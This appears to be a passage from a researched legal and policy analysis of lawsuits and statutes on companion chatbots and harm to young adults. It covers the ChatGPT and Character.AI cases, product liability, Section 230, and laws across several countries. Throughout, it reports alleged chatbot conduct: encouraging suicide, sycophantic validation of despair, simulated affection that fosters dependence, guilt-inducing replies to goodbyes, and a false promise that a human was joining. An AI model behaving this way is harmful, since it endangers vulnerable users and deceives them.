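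An older California case, *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), is more helpful to OpenAI. The parents of a 24-year-old who died by suicide sued the pastors who had counselled him. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no general duty to refer a suicidal person to a professional. The judges worried that such a duty would discourage people from offering help. OpenAI could argue that a general assistant is even less like a therapist than a pastor is. The plaintiffs' best reply is that they allege ChatGPT encouraged suicide, not just that it failed to make a referral.

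### Suicide as an intervening act

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the chain of causation between someone else's negligence and the death. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court recognised an exception for cases in which the defendant's negligence caused a mental condition that left the person unable to resist the impulse. It applied a rule more generous to plaintiffs where the defendant had intended to cause serious distress. Judges have also made exceptions for hospitals and jails, because their duty to the people in their custody includes preventing suicide.

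A company has more arguments in its defence when the person who died was an adult. A jury may easily believe that a 14-year-old did not understand what he was doing, but a company can present a 23-year-old with a master's degree as someone who made his own decision. It can also point to his earlier suicidal thoughts and his prescription for antidepressants. A history of illness does not defeat the claim, because California law requires the defendant's conduct to be a substantial factor in the harm, not the only cause. The parents would still need evidence that different replies from the chatbot would probably have changed the outcome.

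This problem does not arise in every young adult's case. Sam Nelson's parents allege that his overdose was accidental, so the question is whether he relied on ChatGPT's advice. Darian DeCruise survived, and his case will depend more on whether he was already becoming ill.

Some plaintiffs use criminal law to strengthen their negligence claims. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, a court can presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a law meant to prevent that kind of injury. The plaintiffs' petition to the Superior Court of California lists four death cases, including Shamblin's, that use a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, which protects adults as well as children. It may be difficult to prove that a company acted deliberately, because it is unclear whose intention counts when software writes the message.

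### Shared fault and terms of use

Even a company that loses may not have to pay the full damages. Suppose a jury values a family's loss at $5 million and finds the user 60% at fault. In California, the family would receive 40%, or $2 million. In Florida, they would generally receive nothing, because a 2023 law bars people who are more than half at fault for their own harm from recovering damages in negligence cases.

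Courts usually judge a child's fault against a reasonable child of the same age and experience, and an adult's against a reasonable adult. A jury could therefore assign a larger share of the fault to Nelson, who was 19, than to a 16-year-old who followed the same advice about drugs. In suicide cases, some courts refuse to reduce damages for an act that the defendant had a duty to prevent.

Terms of use also bind adults more firmly than minors. A minor can usually cancel a contract, and Garcia did so on her son's behalf. A 23-year-old who clicked "agree" is generally bound by clauses that prohibit certain uses, limit damages or send disputes to a private arbitrator. But a waiver in California cannot normally excuse gross negligence, and a manufacturer cannot use one to escape strict liability for an injury from a defective product.

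Some of these defences are weaker when the user was an adult. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit by the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI blamed his "misuse" of the product, citing terms that required parental permission for users under 18 and prohibited use for self-harm. Shamblin was 23 and needed no permission, so OpenAI could not say that he should not have been using the product. It could still say that he broke the rule about self-harm, though having that rule also suggests that the company expected such use.

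### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability developed around objects such as cars and water heaters. A buyer hurt by a defective heater does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Courts have usually refused to apply strict liability to ideas and words, so a book's publisher is not liable as a manufacturer for what the book inspires someone to do.

In Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI, Judge Conway cited a Florida case in which a Lyft driver hit someone, allegedly because the app had distracted him. The trial court in that case treated the app as a product because the alleged defect was in how it worked, not in any idea it expressed. Conway took the same approach and held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

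In 2023, two courts in California disagreed about whether product liability law applied to social media platforms. In October, Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who was managing hundreds of state cases brought by young users and their families, dismissed their product liability claims. She reasoned that the platforms were not tangible and gave each user a different experience, so they did not fit law designed for standardised goods. But she let the negligence claims proceed, because the companies could owe users reasonable care in designing the platforms whether or not the platforms were products. In November, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was managing the parallel federal cases, examined each feature separately and allowed many of the product claims, because she found that features such as parental controls were comparable to parts of a physical product.

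*AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) describes courts now applying terms from the social media cases, such as "product" and "design choices", to AI. If the California judges handling the ChatGPT cases follow Kuhl, the plaintiffs would lose strict liability but keep ordinary negligence, which would require them to prove that OpenAI was careless.

Separating design from expression is harder with a chatbot than with a social network. On Instagram, other people write the posts and Meta designs the feed, but OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's words, and a habit such as flattery exists only in those words. Conway listed the lack of age checks and Character.AI's use of human mannerisms among the defects that Garcia alleged. An age check would not have stopped a 23-year-old, so his family has to rely on features such as sycophancy, memory and simulated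 affection, which are closest to the expression that courts have traditionally excluded from product liability.

### Defects and warnings

In California a plaintiff has two ways to show that a design is defective. One is to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The other is to show that the design caused the injury. The company then has to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks.

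ChatGPT's alleged false promise that a human was taking over the conversation could fail both tests. Even an adult who knows that ChatGPT is software would expect it not to promise human help that isn't coming, and removing the message would have almost no downside. Memory is a harder case because it makes a chatbot more useful to many people, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial it made no difference to users' emotional or social health over a month. A jury would have to weigh both points against the risk that stored notes could reinforce one person's despair.

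The plaintiffs could also argue that OpenAI showed a safer version was possible when it withdrew the sycophantic update in April 2025. Judges often bar evidence of later repairs so that companies aren't discouraged from making them, but California allows it in strict liability cases.

A product can also be defective because it lacked an adequate warning about a danger the maker knew or should have known about. The plaintiff still has to show that a warning would have prevented the injury. Garcia said she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known the risks, and Conway accepted this as enough at an early stage. The parents of a 23-year-old have no comparable power, so they would have to show that he would have heeded a warning himself, or that someone close to him would have seen it and persuaded him to stop. A notice about emotional reliance would probably have meant little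 to a student who opened ChatGPT in 2023 for help with coursework. A warning after months of nightly conversations might have had a better chance of being heeded.

### What the Garcia order did not decide

Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume Garcia's factual allegations were true. She decided that most of them, if proved, could support a legal claim. She did not find that Character.AI was defective, that anyone had been negligent or that the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

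Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, which left the company free to raise the argument again. She also accepted that the company could assert its users' constitutional right to receive speech. She found only that Garcia had alleged enough to sue Google as the supplier of a component and for aiding Character.AI's wrongdoing. Some accounts go further than she did, including *Judge* (2025), from the legal news service Mealey's, which reported that the chatbot's outputs "are not protected speech" and that Google's involvement made it liable.

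The claim that Google had aided Character.AI relied partly on internal warnings about an earlier Google model. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, points out that Judge Conway could not yet consider what Google had done to correct the problems. Conway decided only that Garcia had alleged a legal duty to prevent the harm, but Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law wrote in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that all four defendants had such a duty.

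Conway dismissed one claim outright, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for such a claim, and the alleged conduct was aimed at Setzer, not his mother. She also dismissed the claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet, and allowed Character.AI's founders to contest the court's authority over them again.

Several of the surviving claims would be weaker for an adult. The negligence per se claim relied on a Florida law about sexual acts shown to children under 16. A claim to recover subscription fees relied partly on a minor's right to cancel contracts. The deceptive-practices claim relied on an allegation that Setzer, like many children his age, was too immature to understand that the character was not real. An adult would have trouble making that allegation but could still allege that a specific false statement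 deceived them.

### Free speech, Section 230 and misuse

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to punish speech, and a court's award of damages can count as punishment. The chatbot companies argue that users have a right to receive what a chatbot writes, just as they have a right to read a disturbing novel. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by an American free-speech group, calls Judge Conway's analysis "cursory" and notes that courts have barred similar claims against other media for decades. The argument is stronger for adults, because the government has more power to restrict what children may see.

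The plaintiffs reply that they are suing over a design rather than an idea. They can also argue that words addressed to one suicidal person differ from a novel on sale to everyone. Courts have disagreed about whether a person can be punished for encouraging suicide. Massachusetts courts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a woman who, at 17, had pressed her 18-year-old boyfriend by phone and text to kill himself. In 2014, however, the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled that a state could punish people for assisting a suicide but not merely for encouraging or advising it. In that case, a man had posed online as a suicidal woman, and one of the people he targeted was 18. If California's judges agreed with Minnesota's, the plaintiffs might lose the part of their case that relies on the law against encouraging suicide.

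Section 230, a federal law, protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It has protected social media companies from many claims about users' posts. Chatbot companies are in a weaker position because their own models compose the replies. They could argue that a model only recombines other people's writing in response to a user's request, and Character.AI could add that users write many of its characters. Conway did not rule on Section 230. The user's age does not affect whether the law applies.

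A company can also argue that the user misused the product in a way it could not foresee. This defence is plausible if someone disguises a dangerous request as fiction to get around a refusal. It is less convincing when a distressed person tells the chatbot how he feels, since OpenAI has published estimates of how often people do so.

OpenAI has also argued that it has no duty to warn others about a dangerous user. In response to a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it said that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026) reports that seven families suing over a school shooting in Canada allege that the company decided not to tell the police about the shooter's violent conversations. If employees knew about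 those conversations, it would be harder for OpenAI to argue that it was unaware of the danger.

When a user is at risk of suicide, a company also has to consider whom to warn. A 16-year-old usually has a parent with legal responsibility, but a 23-year-old may not want his parents to know, and a duty to alert them without his consent would be a serious intrusion. Companies could avoid much of this problem by asking users to name an emergency contact in advance, but only for users who agreed.

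### The ChatGPT cases in California

None of these arguments appears to have been decisive yet in the main group of ChatGPT cases. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California ordered that one San Francisco court manage twelve of them together as JCCP 5431, including Raine's, Shamblin's and DeCruise's. OpenAI supported this coordination, while Raine's father and a bank suing over another death opposed it. It lets the parties share documents and witnesses, and each case can still have its own trial. Murphy also paused all challenges to the complaints until a new judge took over, which delayed any ruling on duty.

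By July the group had grown to about two dozen cases. The plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). The first eight cases alone were expected to involve testimony from at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, according to the petition for those cases.

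More suits followed on October 14. Tech Justice Law announced three, one of which concerns the death of a 15-year-old boy from Lebanon. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, list a fourth suit and report that Tech Justice Law expects the new suits to join the coordinated cases. As of early December, neither a trial date nor a decision on whether OpenAI owed these users a duty had been reported. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, published on December 1, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

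In a federal case over an adult user's death, the judge has ruled only on procedure, not on whether OpenAI owed the user anything. The man's estate claims that ChatGPT drove him to kill his mother and himself. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the case because the mother's estate was already suing in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, as the Daily Journal reported in *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He found "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle the son's claims, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*.

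### Why the states can sue without proving a duty

On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in eight state courts. Florida was the first state to sue, in June, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The eight states share the same lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical.

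The main accusation in the complaints is that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe and reliable when it was not. Bernard and Hendrix write that the complaints cite dangerous medical advice, encouragement of suicide and support for delusions. The complaints also cite sycophancy and simulated emotion as ways of making users dependent.

To win a deception claim under its consumer-protection law, a state generally has to prove that a company made a false or misleading statement that was likely to matter to consumers. It does not have to prove that the company owed a particular user a duty of care, or that ChatGPT caused anyone's death, so it mostly avoids the problems of special relationships, suicide as an intervening act and shared fault. A private plaintiff usually has to prove more. In Florida, for example, Garcia also needed to show that the deception had caused actual damage.

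These laws protect adult consumers, including a 23-year-old subscriber, as much as they protect children. The complaints still emphasise minors, particularly in their claims about data collection. OpenAI's public response also emphasised minors, pointing to the company's "industry-leading age-specific protections", which would not address a complaint about what it told adults.

The potential penalties are large because states can often collect a sum for each violation. If a court counted 100,000 misled subscribers as separate violations at $5,000 each, the total would be $500 million. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reported that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement with Meta over children's safety. States can also ask a court to order changes to the product. Civil penalties normally go to the state, not to injured users.

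A deception claim also depends on what the company said. A judge may treat a vague promise such as "trustworthy" as advertising that nobody takes literally. A company could reduce its legal risk by making fewer promises, without making its chatbot safer. Courts could punish false claims about safety in the states' suits, but those suits cannot establish how much care a chatbot company owes to a suicidal 23-year-old.

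### Character.AI's settlements and bankruptcy

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and others that families had brought in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms. Because the cases settled, no jury considered the evidence and no appeal court reviewed Conway's order. The settlements set no precedent for adults, and the publicly reported cases all concerned minors.

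Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company blamed the high cost of its business and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million and planned an auction with Disney's $20 million offer as the opening bid. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it expected to complete a sale by the end of November or early December and would close the platform if it found no suitable buyer.

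A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims generally have to register them by a deadline or lose them. They are usually unsecured creditors, whom the company pays only after its secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. For example, if a sale brings in $20 million and lenders and lawyers take $8 million, unsecured creditors owed $48 million would share the remaining $12 million, or 25 cents on the dollar. A family with a valid $2 million claim would receive $500,000, possibly after years of argument over the claim's value. A family still waiting for settlement money could be in the same position, unless an insurer or Google had agreed to pay it.

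A bankruptcy court can usually sell a company's assets free of old claims, so the buyer could take over the characters and the technology without taking on the lawsuits. If the chatbot had harmed a 20-year-old before the sale, the new owner might owe her nothing for that harm, even if it kept the service running. If the buyer's version harmed her later, she would have a new claim against the buyer.

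Claimants may still be able to collect from Character.AI's insurers or sue its partners. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the founders and dozens of other employees left for Google in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal. Bankruptcy's pause on lawsuits does not normally cover other defendants. In a 2024 case about the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, the US Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy plan cannot cancel claims against outsiders without the claimants' consent. Conway's decision to keep Google in Garcia's case may therefore especially help people who have not yet sued, although they would still have to prove that Google was responsible.

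## What do statutes and regulators require, and which rules stop at 18?

Courts have not yet decided how much care chatbot companies owe adults, but legislators have begun to write specific rules. American chatbot laws usually give adults two protections: a notice that they are talking to software, and a referral to a crisis service if they write about suicide. Nearly all the rules on features that appear in the lawsuits, such as flattery, simulated romance and memory, apply only to users under 18.

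The table shows the main laws and bills in early December 2026, starting with those that do most for adults.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Who enforces it | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York companion law | All users | Notice at the start and every three hours that the companion is not human; suicide protocol | State attorney general | Since November 2025 |
| California SB 243 | All users, with extra rules for known minors | Notice if users could be misled; suicide protocol; break reminders for minors | Injured users, who can sue | Since January 2026 |
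| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island | All users, with extra rules for minors | Three-hour AI reminders; crisis protocol | Varies | From 2027 |
| Connecticut and Washington | All users, with extra rules for minors | AI reminders every three hours for adults and hourly for minors; crisis protocol | Varies | From 2027 |
| Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon | All users for crisis protocols, minors for three-hour reminders | Crisis protocol; reminders | Varies | From 2027 |
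| China's rules on human-like AI | All users, with extra rules for minors | Limits on encouraging dependence; reminders; crisis response | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Since July 2026 |
| EU AI Act | All users | AI notice; ban on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities | Mainly national authorities | Bans since February 2025, notice since August 2026 |
| UK Online Safety Act | All users for illegal content, minors for other harmful content | Risk assessment and safety measures | Ofcom | Yes, but some chatbots fall outside it |
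| Canada's Safe Social Media bill | Not limited to minors in published summaries | Crisis intervention | A new regulator | No |
| US GUARD Act | Mostly minors, with AI notices for all | Ban on companions for minors; age checks | US and state attorneys general | No |
| California's Adam's Law | Minors, or everyone if the company does not determine ages | Limits on memory, flattery, romance and time; audits | Public prosecutors, injured children and their parents | Mostly from July 2027 |
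| Australia's eSafety codes | Minors | Age checks before sexual or self-harm content | eSafety Commissioner | Since March 2026 |

### California and New York

California and New York passed the first two American laws on companion chatbots, and they define the product differently. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can sustain a relationship over several conversations and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". This definition depends more on what the system can do than on how the company sells it. The law exempts work tools only if they are used solely for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help, so a general assistant that remembers its users and will discuss a breakup probably falls within the law.

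New York's definition is narrower. The New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. The system must remember earlier conversations, ask emotional questions without being prompted and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Replika would almost certainly qualify. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT does not, even if a student talks to it about her loneliness every night.

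Exemptions like this one matter to technology companies. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that companies were trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their main products.

New York does more than California to remind adults that they are talking to software. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires an operator to tell every user that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. California requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Most adults who open Character.AI know that it is software, so the California rule may often require no notice.

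California requires operators to suggest a break every three hours to users they know are minors, but neither California nor New York requires this for adults. New York's three-hour notice goes to all users, but it only has to tell them that they are talking to an AI. A conversation as long as Zane Shamblin's last one, just over four hours, would trigger one such notice after the opening one.

New York and California both require a suicide protocol for users of any age. In New York, anyone operating an AI companion must have a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm and that refers the user to a crisis service (Counsel Stack, *§ 1701. Prohibitions and requirements*, 2026). California requires a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including a crisis referral when a user expresses such thoughts,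 and the company must publish the details.

These rules took effect after Shamblin and Alice Carrier had died, and it is hard to say how much they would have changed. ChatGPT allegedly gave both of them a crisis number at some point. A referral satisfies the most specific part of each law, even if the chatbot then invites the user to keep talking to it instead of calling, and neither law requires a human to join the conversation. A plaintiff could argue that a protocol that fails for hours at a time is not a real protocol, or that "addressing" in New York's law means more than showing a phone number.

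From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish data from the reports. The law limits the reports to a list of items that doesn't include age, so researchers will be able to see how many referrals a company made, but not how many went to people aged 18 to 25 or whether anyone called.

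New York and California differ in who can enforce their laws. In New York, only the attorney general can, by asking a court for an injunction and civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* notes that the penalties go to a suicide prevention fund and that users have no right to sue under the law. California lets anyone injured by a violation, including a 19-year-old, sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. If a court counted ten conversations without the required referral as ten violations, she could claim $10,000 without proving the dollar value of her distress, though she would still have to show that the violations injured her.

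### Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's second chatbot statute, SB 1119, on September 10, 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law is named after Adam Raine and that OpenAI, which his parents are suing, supported it. The bill passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

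The law addresses nearly everything the families in the ChatGPT cases complain about, but only for children. From July 2027, companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from discouraging a child from taking breaks or telling a professional or suitable adult about a health or safety concern. They must do the same to stop it from claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, simulating romantic interest, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, or using flattery out of proportion to the context. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), defines a child as anyone under 18, so the law would not have covered Shamblin, who was 23.

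By default, a child's account will have no memory of past conversations, no push notifications, and limits of one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The rules are slightly looser for users aged 16 and 17, who can return to a saved conversation as long as the company does not use it to build a lasting profile of them. The requirement that companies let parents block access completely applies only to children under 16.

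An adult could still get these protections indirectly, because a company must either determine each user's age or give the child protections to everyone. If it gave them to everyone, a 19-year-old would also have the one-hour limit, and the company could not lift it until it actually knew she was an adult. But she would gain less than a child, because the law calculates penalties "per affected child" and lets only children, or parents acting for them, sue over harm.

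Most large companies will probably determine ages instead. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that phones and app stores will send apps a signal with one of four age bands, the oldest of which is 18 and over. A company could then comply fully with the law without knowing whether a user is 19 or 45. SB 243's rules for minors applied only if the operator knew the user's age, which gave companies a reason not to find out. Adam's Law removes that reason, but it also makes the drop in protection at 18 more abrupt, because companies will be surer which users they can stop protecting.

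The law requires companies to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and to submit to independent audits. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that no other American law requires either for companion chatbots. The first audits are due by January 2029, but companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. That probably exempts most firms that sell only companion apps, even though their products are the ones designed to encourage attachment.

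The law deletes SB 243's rules for minors when it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the replacements do not apply until July 1. Read literally, the chatbot statutes will give a 17-year-old in California no more protection than a 19-year-old for those six months. Legislators probably did not intend this, and companies may keep their existing safeguards.

### The other state laws of 2026

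Eleven states had chatbot laws by June 2026 (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Chatbot laws*), and Hawaii became the twelfth. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) listed the laws in New York, California and Hawaii as in effect in September. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027.

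Crisis protocols are the most consistent protection for adults. Every law compared in MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), which predates Hawaii's law, requires companies to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Georgia and Washington extend this requirement to eating disorders, and Connecticut and Rhode Island extend it to threats against other people. Covering eating disorders could matter a great deal to young adults, since many of these disorders begin between 18 and 24.

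Reminder rules vary more. Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require a reminder every three hours for everyone. Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require them only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require them every hour for minors and every three hours for adults. A student who moves from Portland to Seattle at 19 will therefore get reminders in 2027 that Oregon does not require for adults.

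Washington's strictest design rules are for minors. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the state restricts "manipulative engagement techniques", such as building a romantic bond with a minor or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. The National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) notes that the law also has provisions for adults, but these are mainly the notices and the crisis protocol. The Washington and Oregon laws both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

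Other states have narrower rules that can help adults. Maine, New Jersey and Utah have laws about telling consumers when they are dealing with a chatbot, although these laws are not aimed at companion chatbots. Texas prohibits anyone from developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage a person of any age to harm themselves. That law may rarely apply, because a company whose chatbot starts validating someone's despair can say it never intended this.

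Legislators are also restricting chatbots that pose as therapists. In 2026 the California legislature passed SB 903, which would prohibit offering psychotherapy through a companion chatbot or claiming that the chatbot is a therapist. In mid-September the bill was awaiting Governor Newsom's decision. Illinois passed a similar law in 2025. Such a rule protects young adults as much as minors, but it would not apply to a chatbot that gives emotional advice without calling it therapy.

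### Congress, the White House and the Federal Trade Commission

The best-known federal bill is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age. The bill as introduced would also protect adults. Chatbots would have to state at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes that they are not human. Offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it encourages suicide would be a crime punishable by a fine of up to $100,000. That offence applies whatever the user's age, so it could cover a case like Shamblin's.

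Neither the GUARD Act nor any competing bill has become law. On June 29, 2026, the House of Representatives passed a package of children's online safety measures by a large majority, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that differences with the Senate left its future unclear. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) also described a competing Senate measure as an obstacle. A Senate committee has since advanced four proposals, some on chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators called the House package "toothless".

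Senators introduced more bills to protect minors over the summer. John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June, partly because of concern about children who rely on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes a July proposal that would prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm in children or having romantic interactions with them. Bills about children attract votes from both parties, and they raise fewer constitutional problems than bills that would also protect a 19-year-old from a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

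In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal statute to override many of them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. According to the newsletter Intelligibberish (2026), as of early April Congress had not passed such a statute and the task force had not yet sued a state. No federal statute appears to have overridden the state chatbot laws since then.

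The order says that the proposed federal statute should not override state child-safety laws, which could leave protections for adults less secure than those for children. If Congress followed the order closely, Adam's Law would probably survive, but New York would have to defend its law, which does not mention children.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm, make money from engagement and enforce their age limits. The FTC can order such a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. These studies often take years and their reports are not binding, but the findings can lead to enforcement. The inquiry is about children and teens, so it includes 18- and 19-year-olds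 only if the FTC counts them as teens. The FTC's general power to act against unfair or deceptive practices also covers adults.

### Does the EU ban protect a 19-year-old?

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some kinds of manipulation, though it has no chapter on AI companions. Article 5 bans the sale or use of an AI system that exploits a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

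The article gives no age limit, so it could apply to a 19-year-old, but it would be difficult to show that she was vulnerable because of her age. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 discuss age mainly in terms of children and older people. The evidence that people aged 18 to 21 are easier to influence than older adults is mixed, and a company's lawyers would point this out.

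Other parts of the article may suit her better. If she has a long-standing mental illness, as Carrier did, she could rely on "disability" instead of age. A first episode of psychosis would be harder to classify as a disability, because European law usually defines disability as a long-term impairment. Poverty could count as a social or economic situation, but ordinary loneliness probably could not.

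A separate ban in Article 5 applies whether or not the person is vulnerable. It covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to significant harm. The guilt-inducing replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps are a plausible example of manipulation, but a regulator would have to link them to significant harm, which means more than a few extra minutes of chat.

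Since August 2026, the Act has also required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act does not require a suicide protocol or break reminders for anyone.

### Italy, Britain and Australia

Italy acted against Replika under data-protection law. In February 2023 its privacy regulator, the Garante, ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, finding that the company had no valid legal basis for using people's data, had not informed them properly and had no working age checks. The duties to have a legal basis and to inform users apply to adults too. The case shows that a privacy regulator can act quickly when no chatbot law exists, but the 2023 order was crude because it applied to every Italian user, including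 adults who valued the app.

Britain's Online Safety Act requires online services to protect all users from illegal content, and children from some content that is legal but harmful. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain whatever the victim's age, so the duty on illegal content also protects a 19-year-old. But the Act was written for services where people share content or search for it. The regulator, Ofcom, explained in November 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that users create and share with others, as on Character.AI, and chatbots that search the web. A companion chatbot that only talks privately to one person can fall outside the Act. The government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap.

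Australia's codes are stricter but protect only people under 18. In September 2025, the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registered industry codes that cover AI companions. They took effect in March 2026. A company whose chatbot can produce sexual content or material that encourages self-harm must check users' ages and block minors from that material, but adults who pass the check can access it and get no special protection from it. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million.

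### China and Canada

China's rules on human-like AI services appear to do the most to protect adults from emotional reliance. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft prohibited companies from designing services to addict users, control them psychologically or replace human contact. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave the conversation. If a user of any age clearly stated an intention to die by suicide, a human had to take over and contact a guardian or emergency contact. A final version took effect in July 2026, with additional limits for minors.

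These duties would address several of the complaints in the American lawsuits, including the false promise of human help that ChatGPT allegedly made to Shamblin. They also require a company to watch private conversations closely, in a country where the same rules restrict political speech. A young man who knows that a stranger may read his messages and phone his family might confide in nobody.

Canada's government introduced its Safe Social Media bill in 2026. BetaKit reported that the bill would create a regulator for social media and chatbots, and would penalize chatbot makers that fail to intervene in a crisis involving possible suicide, self-harm or violence. BetaKit did not describe this duty as limited to minors. If it covers adults too, a future user in Carrier's position could complain to a Canadian regulator, whereas Carrier's mother had to sue in California.

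### The case for a general duty of care

Most of the laws so far list specific features that companies must remove, such as flattery, or add, such as a crisis number. A general duty of care would instead require companies to look for foreseeable harms themselves and take reasonable steps to prevent them. Its main advantage is that it can cover features nobody has invented yet.

The November 2026 proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation would create a duty of care, but only towards minors. The group argues that engagement is profitable, voluntary promises are weak, and teenagers may move to the apps with the fewest protections. It cites Common Sense Media's rating of ChatGPT for Teens as an "unacceptable risk", partly because the product did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional. The group believes a company that had to test for such failures and publish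 the results would probably have found this one before release. The duty would also give families a clearer route to court if prevention failed.

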